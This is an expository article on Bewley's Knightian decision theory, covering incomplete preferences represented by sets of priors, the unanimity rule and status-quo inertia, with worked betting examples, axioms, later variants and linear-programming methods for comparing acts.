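# Knightian decision theory: incomplete preferences and keeping the status quo

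## Background: acting when probabilities are unknown

Knightian decision theory is a theory of choice for people who do not know the probabilities of the outcomes they face. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, the Yale economist Truman Bewley (2002) describes a decision maker who holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, prefers one option to another only if every distribution in the set favours it, and keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. The theory is named after Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Bewley thought the model could explain several facts that are puzzling under the standard theory of rational choice, such as rigid wages, missing insurance markets and the rarity of bets between people who plainly disagree.

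### States, acts and expected utility

*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011), a survey of theories that do without a single probability distribution, gives the example of an investor who is thinking of putting money into a beach resort. The resort will do badly if the beach turns rainy or the sea rises, and well otherwise. A *state* is a way the world may turn out, so far as it matters to the decision and is outside the investor's control. An *act* is something she can do, in this case investing or keeping the money. Each act has a definite consequence in every state, so a table with a row for each act and a column for each state describes the whole problem. Pascal's wager already had this form in the seventeenth century, with a pious and a worldly life as the acts and God's existence or non-existence as the states.

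Comparing acts requires numbers that reflect how much the consequences matter to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the usual way of finding them with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, and the person is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities. If the person is indifferent when the lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is assigned 3/4. These numbers are called *utilities*. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them are not. Utilities also account for ordinary risk aversion, because if someone values a second thousand dollars less than the first, the second thousand adds less utility.

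With utilities in place, an act is a list of payoffs, one for each state. A *prior* is one probability distribution over the states. The *expected utility* of an act x under a prior π is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state:

E_π[x] = π(1)·x(1) + π(2)·x(2) + … + π(n)·x(n)

Suppose that the resort yields 10 if the climate holds and −5 if it does not, that keeping the money yields 0, and that the investor puts probability 0.7 on the climate holding. Investing then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so she invests. A *Bayesian* is a person who has one prior, chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and revises the prior by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

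The case for maximising expected utility under a prior rests largely on axioms. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of plausible conditions behaves as if they were doing this. One of his conditions is *completeness*: given any two acts, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Another is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

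Completeness seems a safer assumption for a choice between two similar portfolios than for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of two more people learning to read or two more people living to sixty. If a preference is whatever a person would choose, completeness holds automatically, because she will choose something. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, she may not have formed such a judgement, and many philosophers don't consider that irrational.

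### Risk and uncertainty in Knight

Knight came to probability through the theory of profit. Under perfect competition, prices fall to costs and profit vanishes, and he wanted to know why real businesses still make profits and losses. He thought the answer lay in an ambiguity in the word "risk", which covered both hazards people can measure and hazards they cannot. A champagne maker, for example, loses a steady share of his bottles to bursting. He treats the loss as a cost, like labour or materials, and passes it on to his customers, so nobody earns a profit by bearing it. Insurance likewise turns losses from fire into a fixed cost by pooling many buildings. Knight held that a hazard businesses can measure and pool is in effect not an uncertainty.

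Knight classified probability judgements by their basis. We can calculate the chance of rolling a six on a perfect die, and we can use records of similar buildings to find the chance of a fire. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can do neither, because his situation is too nearly unique for there to be a useful class of similar cases. He relies instead on an estimate and some feeling for how far to trust it. Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for situations like this, where nobody can measure the hazard, though he granted that there is no sharp line between them and insurable ones.

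Knight was not mainly concerned with how one person should act under uncertainty. He conceded that when only a single isolated case is at stake, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, though he added that intelligent people seldom see a case as wholly isolated. He also held that a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, and has to bet, must bet as if the colours were equally likely.

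A Bayesian's probabilities are degrees of belief, and she has one for every event, however little evidence there is. Suppose she puts 0.5 on heads for a coin she has seen tossed ten thousand times, and 0.5 on copper costing more in twenty years than it does today. A bet on the coin and a bet on copper with the same payoffs have the same expected utility, so she takes both or neither. The thin evidence about copper may make her quicker to change her mind later, but it doesn't affect the odds she accepts now. This is why Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, as Bewley remarks, has no interesting consequences in Bayesian theory.

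A separate question is whether a reasonable person must have a single prior. In 2010, Gilboa and Marinacci entered data for two imaginary 70-year-old smokers, a man and a woman with the same cholesterol and blood pressure, into five online heart-disease calculators. The calculators put the man's ten-year risk between 25% and 53% and the woman's between 11% and 27%. Savage's axioms give each smoker a reason to settle on one number but don't help in finding it. If a smoker has good grounds for choosing 25%, those grounds ought to persuade other people too. Without such grounds, it is odd to base a large decision on that number.

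Bewley's own objection was that Bayesian theory predicts more betting than we observe. Suppose two people with the same aims, constraints and information reach different decisions. If exactly one decision is best under each possible prior, as is the case under standard mathematical conditions, two Bayesians who disagree in this way must have different priors. They could then find a bet that each expects to win. Yet people disagree over joint decisions all the time and rarely bet outside casinos and race tracks. One possible explanation is that each suspects the other of secretly knowing more, but Bewley found that hard to reconcile with how attached people usually are to their own decisions.

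### Bewley's two changes to the standard theory

Bewley first dropped completeness and kept essentially all the other axioms. Where the full list of axioms yields one prior, the shortened list yields a *set of priors*, by a theorem whose substance he credits to earlier authors. Preference then follows the *unanimity rule*:

x is preferred to y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every prior π in the set.

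If x has higher expected utility under some priors and y has higher expected utility under others, the two acts are *incomparable*. A wider set of priors represents more Knightian uncertainty and makes more pairs of acts incomparable. With only one prior, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility. Expected utility also still applies to bets with known probabilities, such as those on dice and roulette wheels, because every prior assigns the same probabilities to their outcomes.

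Under the unanimity rule alone, any choice among incomparable acts would be arbitrary. Bewley's other change addresses this by assuming that a person has a *status quo*, an act or plan already in place, and leaves it only for something she prefers to it by the unanimity rule. He worked out three versions of this *inertia assumption* for different settings. He claimed only that inertia is consistent with rationality, and conjectured that real people show it. A person who moved from the status quo to something incomparable with it would be just as rational.

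Bewley's theory predicts less than the Bayesian one. An economist who knows a Bayesian's prior and utilities can predict what she will choose, except when her best options tie. From the set of priors of Bewley's decision maker, the economist can predict only that her choice will be *undominated*, meaning that she prefers no available alternative to it, and that if she leaves the status quo, she prefers her new position to it. Two people with identical preferences may settle on different acts and both stay where they are. Bewley admitted that this indeterminacy might count as a defect, but he suspected that it was real.

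He was originally trying to explain why wages are rigid, why firms lay workers off instead of cutting their pay, and why long-term contracts are so inflexible. He used the concepts of risk aversion and asymmetric information, in which one side knows something that the other does not. He reports that "exasperation and defeat" in this attempt led him to the Knightian model, which he hoped would better explain wage contracts. Yale's Cowles Foundation released the resulting paper, *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), as a discussion paper, and a journal published it sixteen years later with a few small editorial changes.

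Bewley claimed only his theory's emphasis on inertia as new, saying he had not found it stated or defended elsewhere. Robert Aumann had already studied incomplete preferences in the 1960s, and the statisticians Smith, Williams and Walley had worked with sets of priors. Bewley also thought it might be unfair to use Knight's name, because Knight's meaning is not entirely clear. The urn example supports this doubt, because a man who treats unknown colours as equally likely behaves like a Bayesian with a prior of one half.

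### A bet refused on both sides

A small invented example is enough to show the rule at work. There are two states. The decision maker's priors give state 1 every probability p from 0.4 to 0.6, and the status quo pays 0 in both states. Someone offers a bet that wins x in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2. Its expected utility is

p·x − (1 − p)·1

which rises with p, so the least favourable prior is p = 0.4. There the bet is worth 0.4x − 0.6, and this is above zero only if x exceeds 1.5. At any lower x at least one prior counts against the bet, and at exactly 1.5 one prior is neutral, so the decision maker stays at 0.

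The opposite bet wins x in state 2 and loses 1 in state 1. Its least favourable prior is p = 0.6, which gives state 2 a probability of 0.4, so she again accepts only if x exceeds 1.5.

| Bet | Value at p = 0.4 | Value at p = 0.5 | Value at p = 0.6 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On state 1, x = 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| On state 2, x = 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | refuse |
| On state 1, x = 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | accept |
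| On state 2, x = 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | accept |

At even odds, where x = 1, Bewley's decision maker turns down both sides. A Bayesian could do that only if her prior were exactly one half. She would then be indifferent, and the slightest improvement in the odds would make her bet. At x = 1.1 every Bayesian wants at least one of the two bets, but Bewley's decision maker refuses both, and does so until x passes 1.5. She is not indifferent between betting and not betting at x = 1.1. She finds them incomparable, because some of her priors favour each bet and others oppose it. The payoffs have to be in utility for this test to work, since with money at stake a sufficiently risk-averse Bayesian might also decline both sides at slightly favourable odds.

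The same numbers can be read as prices. The decision maker in the example will buy a ticket that pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2 only below 0.4, her lowest probability for state 1. She will sell it only above 0.6, her highest, and between those prices she does not trade. So when she weighs a bet, she gives the gain its lowest probability and the loss its highest. (One sentence in Bewley's text reverses this, evidently by mistake, since it contradicts his own buying and selling prices.) The prices also resolve his puzzle about disagreement. One person buys the ticket only below her lowest probability and another sells only above his highest, so they can bet only if her lowest exceeds his highest. Someone whose probabilities for state 1 run from 0.5 to 0.7 disagrees with the decision maker in the example, but no price suits them both.

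This kind of caution can make her miss a sure gain. At x = 1.4 she refuses each bet when it is offered alone, although the two together would pay 0.4 in either state. If the bets are offered as a package, or if she foresees both offers, taking both beats the status quo under every prior, and a plan to refuse both would be dominated. She misses the sure gain only if the offers come one at a time and each is a surprise.

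*Maxmin expected utility*, the main rival rule for choosing with a set of priors, ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic basis in 1989. Because every act gets a number, the ranking is complete and needs no status quo. Starting from a payoff of 0, a person who follows maxmin accepts and refuses exactly the same bets as Bewley's decision maker. Their choices can differ when they already hold a bet. Suppose each owns the even-odds bet on state 1 and can hand it back. Its lowest expected utility is −0.2, so the maxmin person would pay up to 0.2 to get rid of it. Bewley's decision maker keeps it unless someone pays her more than 0.2 to give it up, because its expected utility is 0.2 under the prior p = 0.6.

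## Checking that preferences fit a set of priors

The betting example stipulated that the decision maker's priors ranged from 0.4 to 0.6. With a real person, an observer can only find out which acts she prefers to which others, and then work out whether any set of priors would produce those preferences under the unanimity rule. Bewley gives axioms that settle this question. If her preferences satisfy all of them, such a set exists. The axioms concern only her preferences, and the status quo comes in later, with the inertia assumption about what she does when she has no preference.

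### The axioms and the theorem

There are finitely many states, and payoffs are in utility. The expression x ≻ y means the person prefers act x to act y. An *event* B is a set of states, such as those in which it rains, and x ≻_B y means she would prefer x to y if she knew B had occurred. The act x_B pays the same as x in the states of B and 0 elsewhere. The ticket e_A pays 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. For some events A, such as rolling a six with a fair die, everyone agrees on a probability q(A).

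| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional preference | x ≻_B y exactly when x_B ≻ y_B | Once she knows B, payoffs outside B are irrelevant |
| Monotonicity | If x pays at least as much as y in every state and more in some state, x ≻ y | More utility is better |
| Transitivity and irreflexivity | x ≻ y and y ≻ z imply x ≻ z; never x ≻ x | Preferences are strict and do not run in circles |
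| Openness | If y ≻ x, then y′ ≻ x for every y′ close enough to y | A tiny change in payoffs does not undo a preference |
| Independence | For 0 < a < 1, y ≻ z exactly when ax + (1 − a)y ≻ ax + (1 − a)z | Mixing two acts with the same third act leaves their ranking alone |
| Known probabilities | e_A is equivalent to q(A) for certain | A ticket on a fair die is worth its odds |

Two acts are equivalent if they compare in the same way with every third act. (Bewley's printed definition extends this to comparisons made after any piece of news. He cannot have meant that, because the news that A has occurred makes the ticket worth 1.)

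Theorem 1 states that if preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a closed convex set Π of priors such that

x ≻_B y if and only if E_π[x | B] > E_π[y | B] for every π in Π.

Here E_π[x | B] is the expected utility of x after updating π on B. Every prior in Π agrees with the known probabilities and gives every state a positive probability. "Convex" means that Π contains all weighted averages of its members. Including these averages doesn't change the preferences, since an average of two priors that both favour x also favours x. Conversely, anyone who follows the unanimity rule with such a set satisfies all the axioms, so one clear violation shows that no such set fits.

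### How the proof works

The proof first reduces all comparisons to comparisons with 0. For any two acts y and z, mixing each half and half with −z, which reverses the sign of every payoff of z, gives (y − z)/2 and 0. By independence, the person prefers y to z exactly when she prefers (y − z)/2 to 0. Mixing an act with 0 only scales it down, so by independence again, this holds exactly when she prefers y − z to 0. The acts she prefers to 0 therefore determine all her other preferences.

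Let K be the set of these favourable gambles. K is a cone, meaning that if it contains a gamble, it also contains the same gamble at any larger or smaller stakes. K is also convex. If she prefers both x and y to 0, then she prefers the mixture ax + (1 − a)y to ax by independence, and ax to 0 by scaling, so she prefers the mixture to 0 by transitivity. K contains every gamble that gains in some state and loses in none, by monotonicity. It contains none of its boundary points, by openness, and it excludes 0, by irreflexivity.

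The priors come from the shape of K, which is an open convex cone. If a gamble w lies outside K, a flat surface through 0 separates them, with all of K strictly on one side and w on the other side or on the surface. This means there are weights π(1), …, π(n) for which the weighted sum of payoffs is positive for every gamble in K and zero or negative for w. The weights are all positive because K contains a ticket on each single state, so dividing them by their total makes them a prior. Let Π be the set of all priors that give every gamble in K a positive expected utility. For each gamble that she doesn't prefer to nothing, at least one prior in Π gives a zero or negative expected utility, so a gamble belongs to K exactly when every prior in Π gives it a positive expected utility.

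Every prior must give an event A its known probability, q(A). The person prefers any sure amount slightly above q(A) to the ticket on A, and prefers the ticket to any sure amount slightly below q(A). Each prior's probability for A must therefore lie between every such pair of amounts, and q(A) is the only number that does.

### The picture with two states

With two states, the cone can be drawn on a graph with the payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis, the payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis, and the status quo at the origin. Under a prior that gives state 1 probability p, the acts with the same expected utility as the status quo form a straight line through the origin with slope −p/(1 − p). As p goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the slope goes from −2/3 to −3/2.

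Acts above both lines are better than the status quo, and acts below both are worse. Acts in the two wedges between the lines are incomparable to it. The even-odds bet (1, −1) is in the lower right wedge, while (2, −1) is above both lines. Changing the status quo shifts the lines but keeps their slopes the same, because only differences in payoffs matter.

A narrower set of priors brings the lines closer together. When they coincide, the wedges disappear and leave a single line of indifference, as in Savage's theory. Bewley's general definition is that a preference is complete if every act that a person ranks neither above nor below x has acts arbitrarily close to it that she does rank above or below x. This definition allows indifference lines but not wedges, so a preference is complete exactly when Π contains one prior.

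Two states are also a special case because the lowest and highest probability of state 1 then determine every preference. Bewley warns that this can fail with three or more states, where the set of priors may be "round". Suppose one person's set contains the priors (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), with all their averages, while another person's contains every prior that gives each of the three states between 0.2 and 0.5. Both people have the same lowest and highest probability for every event, so an observer who recorded only their prices for tickets on events could not tell them apart. Their preferences still differ over a bet that wins 9 in state 1, loses 5 in state 2 and pays nothing in state 3. The bet is worth 0.3, 3.5 and 0.2 under the first person's three priors, so she prefers it to nothing. The second person also has the prior (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), under which the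 bet is worth −0.7, and finds it incomparable with nothing.

### Recovering the utilities

Theorem 1 assumes that payoffs are already given in utility. In Theorem 2, Bewley derives the utilities as well, using Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which an act assigns to each state a lottery over ordinary consequences with known odds. He adds three assumptions: the person can compare any two lotteries once she knows the state, her ranking of lotteries is the same in every state, and she isn't indifferent between all consequences.

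Each lottery then gets a number, as Bangkok did in the holiday example, with the best consequence at 1 and the worst at 0. Replacing every lottery in an act with its number turns the act into a list of utilities, and the proof of Theorem 1 applies with small changes. This gives one utility function and a set of priors, so incompleteness can arise only from events whose probability nobody knows.

### Earlier versions, and a test without lotteries

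Bewley credits several precursors. Aumann (1962) gave conditions under which some linear utility function agrees with an incomplete ordering, meaning that if x is preferred to y, x gets the higher number. He did not connect this with Knight. Smith (1961) informally presented what amounts to Theorem 1, and Williams (1976) and Walley (1981, 1982) made it rigorous. They worked directly with the cone of acceptable gambles and assumed that people accept a gamble only if they prefer it to zero. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, add Giron and Rios, who derived the same rule from similar axioms in 1980.

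All these approaches need payoffs that can be mixed in any proportion. Alon and Lehrer avoid this requirement by using only a person's judgments that one event is at least as likely as another. In their model, a person judges event A at least as likely as event B exactly when every prior in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. Their main axiom rests on the idea that a state adds the same weight to any event it joins. Suppose an intelligence analyst judges democracy in a country at least as likely as military rule. She must then judge "democracy or partition" at least as likely as "military rule or partition".

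Their full axiom applies this idea to lists of paired events. Suppose every state appears as often among the first events of the pairs as among the second. If the first event is at least as likely as the second in every pair but the last, then in the last pair the second event must be at least as likely as the first. The last pair may be repeated any number of times. If someone's judgements are complete, the axiom only rules out contradictions, but if they have gaps, it also fills in the comparisons that follow from those already made. Because this approach compares only events, several sets of priors may fit the same judgements, so Alon and Lehrer use the largest.

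### How much independence requires

Bewley's proof relies mainly on independence, and it is easy to find sensible people who violate it. Someone who follows maxmin with priors from 0.4 to 0.6 on state 1 prefers a sure 0.45 to a ticket that pays 1 in state 1, because the ticket's lowest expected utility is 0.4. Mixing each option half and half with a ticket that pays 1 in state 2 turns the first ticket into a sure 0.5. It turns the sure 0.45 into a bet that pays 0.225 in state 1 and 0.725 in state 2, with a lowest expected utility of only 0.425. Her preference reverses because the added ticket hedges the state 1 ticket, whereas the sure payment has no risk to hedge. Under the unanimity rule, the sure 0.45 and the state 1 ticket are incomparable both before and after the mixing, which only halves the difference in their expected utilities under each prior.

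Bewley says that he kept the standard axioms, including independence, because they have some normative justification, even though experiments seem to show people violating them. His justification is that when a lottery with known odds is repeated many times, its average result approaches its expected value, and it would be foolish to ignore that. This argument gives little support to independence for a single decision with unknown odds. He offers the two theorems only to show that incomplete preferences are compatible with very strong notions of rationality.

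For economic applications he proposes weaker conditions, his Assumptions 10 and 11. Preferences still have to be transitive, irreflexive and monotone, and to ignore payoffs outside an event known to be true. Independence and openness are gone. In their place he assumes that there is a set of priors, each giving every state a positive probability, such that

x ≻_B y implies E_π[x − y | B] > 0 for every π in the set.

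Under the weaker conditions, every act the person prefers to the status quo still lies above both lines in the two-state picture, but she may not prefer every act that does. So if she turns down a bet with higher expected utility than the status quo under every prior, she contradicts Theorem 1 but not the weaker conditions. She contradicts both if she prefers a bet with lower expected utility than the status quo under any of the priors.

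These conditions are enough for Bewley's purposes, because his predictions concern trades that people do not make, but they are a poor basis for estimating someone's priors. If a set satisfies the one-way condition, so does every smaller set inside it, down to a single prior. An observer therefore cannot tell from the preferences alone how much Knightian uncertainty the person faces, unless the observer adopts a convention such as taking the largest set that fits.

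### Doubts about values

A person may be unable to compare two options even when she knows all the probabilities. A patient may know the exact odds of two treatments, one offering a longer life and the other better mobility, and still be unable to rank them because she hasn't settled how much each outcome matters. More information about the odds won't help her. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes this "indecisiveness in tastes" from "indecisiveness in beliefs", which is what the Knightian model describes. Indecisive tastes correspond to a single prior and a set of utility functions, and the paper gives axioms for that model too. It also shows that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness characterises the two models jointly.

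In Bewley's Theorem 2, the assumption that a person can rank all lotteries once she knows the state rules out indecisive tastes. An observer can test this assumption by offering her choices among lotteries with known odds. If she hesitates, that is evidence against Bewley's model, even if she seems to be keeping the status quo. A person with indecisive tastes may also be unsure about the odds. Borie (2023), in *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*, axiomatises a model with both many priors and many utility functions. This model is more realistic for such a person, but an observer then has to separate incomparability that comes from her beliefs from incomparability that comes from her tastes.

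### When one prior is enough

Later work varies the unanimity rule and usually starts from *weak* preference, where f ≽ g means that f is at least as good as g. Under Bewley's rule, f ≽ g when E_p[f] ≥ E_p[g] for every prior p in the set. *Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper, 2011) studies the opposite rule, under which one supporting prior is enough. Any two acts are then comparable, but transitivity fails. With priors from 0.4 to 0.6, the even-odds bet has expected utilities from −0.2 to 0.2. A sure −0.1 is therefore at least as good as the bet, and the bet is at least as good as a sure 0.1. Transitivity would make a sure −0.1 at least as good as a sure 0.1, which is false.

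Lehrer and Teper also combine the two rules by using several sets of priors. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, call the result *generalized Bewley preferences*, where f ≽ g when f is at least as good as g under every prior in at least one set. This is Bewley's rule if there is only one set, and Lehrer and Teper's if every set contains only one prior. Independence still holds, so every comparison still depends only on the difference in payoffs, but the set of favourable differences is now a union of convex cones, which need not itself be convex. Bewley's proof used transitivity to establish convexity, and adding full transitivity here gives his model again.

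Nakamura and Yanagita weaken transitivity. They require only that if a sure x is at least as good as f, and f is at least as good as a sure y, then x is at least as good as y. This holds exactly when every two of the sets have a prior in common. Suppose that one set gives state 1 probabilities from 0.3 to 0.4 and another gives it 0.6 to 0.7. Under the first set, a sure 0.4 is at least as good as a ticket on state 1, and under the second, the ticket is at least as good as a sure 0.6. The condition fails because a sure 0.4 is worse than a sure 0.6. This could not happen if the two sets overlapped.

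Completeness and this mild condition together force a single prior when there are only two states, but not when there are more. Nakamura and Yanagita show that a person who satisfies both can be described as averaging two numbers. The first is the advantage of f over g under the worst prior for f in the set of priors most favourable to f. The second is that advantage under the best prior for f in the least favourable set. She finds f at least as good as g when the average is zero or more.

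### Giving some priors less weight

Under unanimity, one prior that counts very slightly against a change can block it, even if all the others promise a large gain. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, gives the example of a central bank's chairperson whose advisers disagree in this way. He replaces the sharp boundary of the set with a tolerance η(p) for every possible prior p:

f ≽ g if and only if E_p[f] + η(p) ≥ E_p[g] for every p.

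The number η(p) is the largest expected loss under p that the decision maker will accept. It is zero for at least one prior and infinite for any prior she ignores altogether. If η takes only the values zero and infinity, the rule is Bewley's.

Losses that are each within the tolerance can add up to one that exceeds it. In one of Faro's examples there are two states, p is the probability of state 1, and the tolerance is η(p) = (p − 1/2)². The act (1, 0) is at least as good as (1/4, 1/4), which is at least as good as (0, 3/8). At p = 0, these comparisons involve losses of 1/4 and 1/8, and the tolerance is 1/4. Comparing (1, 0) directly with (0, 3/8) involves a loss of 3/8, which exceeds the tolerance, and the two acts are incomparable.

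Strict preferences can even form a cycle. Faro imagines four bets on a race between a famous horse and four unknown ones. Every bet pays 100 if the famous horse wins. Otherwise it pays 100, 90, 80 or 70, depending on which unknown horse wins, and the four amounts rotate by one place from each bet to the next. Moving to the next bet gains 30 if one particular unknown horse wins and loses 10 if any of the other three does. A decision maker who tolerates an expected loss of 10 times the probability that the famous horse is beaten strictly prefers each bet to the one before it, and the first bet to the last. Faro accepts that she might pay to go round such a cycle, as a consequence of listening to less trusted advisers.

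Independence now holds in only one direction, as Nakamura (2026) notes in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* Mixing both acts with a third preserves an existing preference but can also create a new one, because mixing shrinks the loss while the tolerance stays the same. In Faro's two-state example, halving all the payoffs makes (1/2, 0) at least as good as (0, 3/16), although the full-size acts were incomparable. An observer can therefore look for such tolerances by offering the same exchange at different stakes, since the stakes never affect the answer under Bewley's rule.

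Faro proves that restoring either transitivity or full independence gives exactly Bewley's rule. Restoring completeness instead gives expected utility with one prior, so in his model someone with graded confidence in different priors cannot compare every pair of acts.

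## Choosing the set of priors and comparing two acts

Bewley's theorem guarantees that a set of priors exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms. To decide by the unanimity rule, a person has to write the set down. She can do this by stating the prices at which she would buy and sell simple bets, since each price rules out some priors. To compare two acts, she then looks for the prior least favourable to one of them.

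### From prices to priors

As in the betting example, a person's highest buying price for a ticket on an event equals her lowest probability for it, called her *lower probability*, and her lowest selling price equals her *upper probability*. An interviewer only needs to ask about buying prices, because selling a ticket on rain at 0.6 has the same payoffs as buying a ticket on dry weather at 0.4. The person can also name buying prices for more complicated gambles. If she would pay up to c for a gamble g, every prior in her set must give g an expected utility of at least c.

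Her answers may conflict. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and for each candidate she would pay up to 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if that candidate wins. She would then pay nearly 1.2 for three tickets that together pay exactly 1. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, require prices to "avoid sure loss", meaning that no combination of purchases at those prices costs more than the most it could pay. If her prices fail this test, no prior fits all of them and she has to lower some.

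These prices are in utility, but people quote prices in money, and money prices also depend on attitude to risk. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give two ways to deal with this. The first uses small prizes. As the prize shrinks, risk aversion matters less, and the width of the range of sure amounts that she cannot rank against the ticket, divided by the prize, approaches the gap between her upper and lower probabilities. The second compares the ticket with lotteries that offer the same prize at known odds. She cannot rank the two when the lottery's chance of winning is between her lower and upper probabilities, whatever the prize and whatever her utility function.

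### Why intervals for single states are not enough

Suppose there are three states and a person's set contains the priors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), along with all their mixtures. Her status quo pays 0 in every state, and she is considering the act (3, −2, 1).

| Prior | Expected utility of (3, −2, 1) | In her set? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.1 | yes |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.1 | yes |
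| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.5 | yes |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | −0.1 | no |

The act has positive expected utility under all three of her priors, and therefore under every mixture of them, so she prefers it to the status quo. An interviewer who asked only about tickets on single states would learn that state 1 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, state 2 between 0.3 and 0.5, and state 3 between 0.2 and 0.5. The prior in the last row fits all three intervals but makes the act worse than the status quo, so he would conclude that she does not prefer the act.

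That prior is not a mixture of the other three. Any mixture that gives state 3 a probability of 0.3 must put a weight of one third on (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so it gives state 1 a probability of at least 0.27. Tickets on pairs of states would not help the interviewer, because a ticket on "state 1 or state 2" is the reverse of a ticket on state 3. Prices for events alone therefore do not determine her preferences, as Bewley warned. For this reason, *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) uses prices for gambles instead.

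In this example, the intervals and one more question are enough to recover the person's original set exactly. She would pay up to 1.1 for the gamble (3, 0, 1), since that is its lowest expected utility over her set. This price excludes the prior (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), under which the gamble is worth only 0.9. Constraints that link states can also come from direct comparisons. For example, if she judges rain at least twice as likely as snow, every prior must satisfy π(rain) − 2π(snow) ≥ 0.

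### The calculation

To compare acts f and g, let h = f − g be the difference between their payoffs in each state. Suppose she has given buying prices c₁, …, c_k for gambles g₁, …, g_k. Nakharutai and colleagues find the lowest expected value of h with a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that ordinary software solves:

minimise h(1)·π(1) + … + h(n)·π(n)

subject to E_π[g_i] ≥ c_i for each i, π(1) + … + π(n) = 1, and π(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.

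If the minimum is positive, she prefers f. To check whether she prefers g, she repeats the calculation with g − f. If neither minimum is positive, she has no strict preference, and when both are negative, the acts are incomparable.

When she starts from a list of priors, as in the three-state example, she only has to check the corners of the set and doesn't need a linear program. The expected utility of h under a mixture of priors is the same mixture of its expected utilities under each prior, so the minimum always occurs at a corner.

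Every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem with the same answer. Here the dual is to find the largest sure amount she could secure by accepting h and offsetting it with trades at her own prices. In the three-state example, she would buy (3, 0, 1) at 1.1 and sell two tickets on state 2 at 0.5 each. These trades pay (3, −2, 1) and cost a net 0.1. Accepting h gives her the same payoffs at no cost, so h is worth at least 0.1 to her. She can therefore justify her preference without mentioning priors.

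The dual also saves time, because only the sign of the minimum matters. She doesn't prefer f if h is worth zero or less under even one admissible prior, and she does prefer it if some set of trades secures a positive amount. Nakharutai and colleagues use an algorithm that works on both problems at once and stop it as soon as the sign is clear.

Comparing acts by their separate ranges is a mistake. In the two-state example with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, the act (1.1, 0.1) is worth between 0.5 and 0.7, and the act (1, 0) between 0.4 and 0.6. *Interval dominance*, a stricter rule, ranks one act above another only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. The rule leaves these two acts unranked, although the first pays 0.1 more in both states.

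Comparing only the lowest values, as maxmin does, errs in the other direction by ranking some acts that are incomparable. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that the lowest value of a difference is never more than the difference between the lowest values. A ticket that pays 1 in state 1 has a lowest value of 0.4, and a ticket that pays 0.9 in state 2 has a lowest value of 0.36, so maxmin prefers the first. But exchanging the second for the first loses 0.14 when state 1 has probability 0.4, so the tickets are incomparable.

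The linear program allows priors that give some states a probability of zero, which Bewley's theorem excludes. If f has a higher payoff than g in one of those states and the same payoff in all others, the minimum expected advantage of f is zero, and the program does not show that f is better. Checking first whether one act's payoff is at least as high as the other's in every state avoids this problem.

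### How wide the set should be

A wider set of priors makes more acts incomparable, so the person leaves the status quo less often. If the set contains every possible prior, she leaves only for an act that pays more in every state, and few real proposals do. Bewley expected investors to show a milder form of this caution and rarely take up opportunities they found hard to evaluate. If the set is close to a single prior, she shows little of this caution.

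A simple way to control the width is to start from a best guess π₀ and choose a number δ between 0 and 1. The *linear-vacuous mixture*, which *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) gives as a standard example, values an act x at

(1 − δ)·E_π₀[x] + δ·(the lowest payoff of x).

This is the lowest expected utility of x when the true prior is a mixture of π₀, with weight 1 − δ, and any other distribution, with weight δ. Suppose π₀ gives the three states equal probability. The act (3, −2, 1) then has an expected utility of 2/3 and a lowest payoff of −2, so she prefers it to 0 only if δ is below 1/4. The act (2, −0.5, 0.5) has the same expected utility, but its lowest payoff is −0.5, so she prefers it to 0 for any δ below 4/7. A person who cannot defend an exact value of δ can calculate this break-even value and ask whether her doubts about π₀ justify a larger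 δ.

If she has data, she can use a statistical test to choose the set, and if several experts disagree, she can include all their forecasts. She still has to decide how strict the test should be or how many experts to include. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, argues that this decision should depend on what is at stake.

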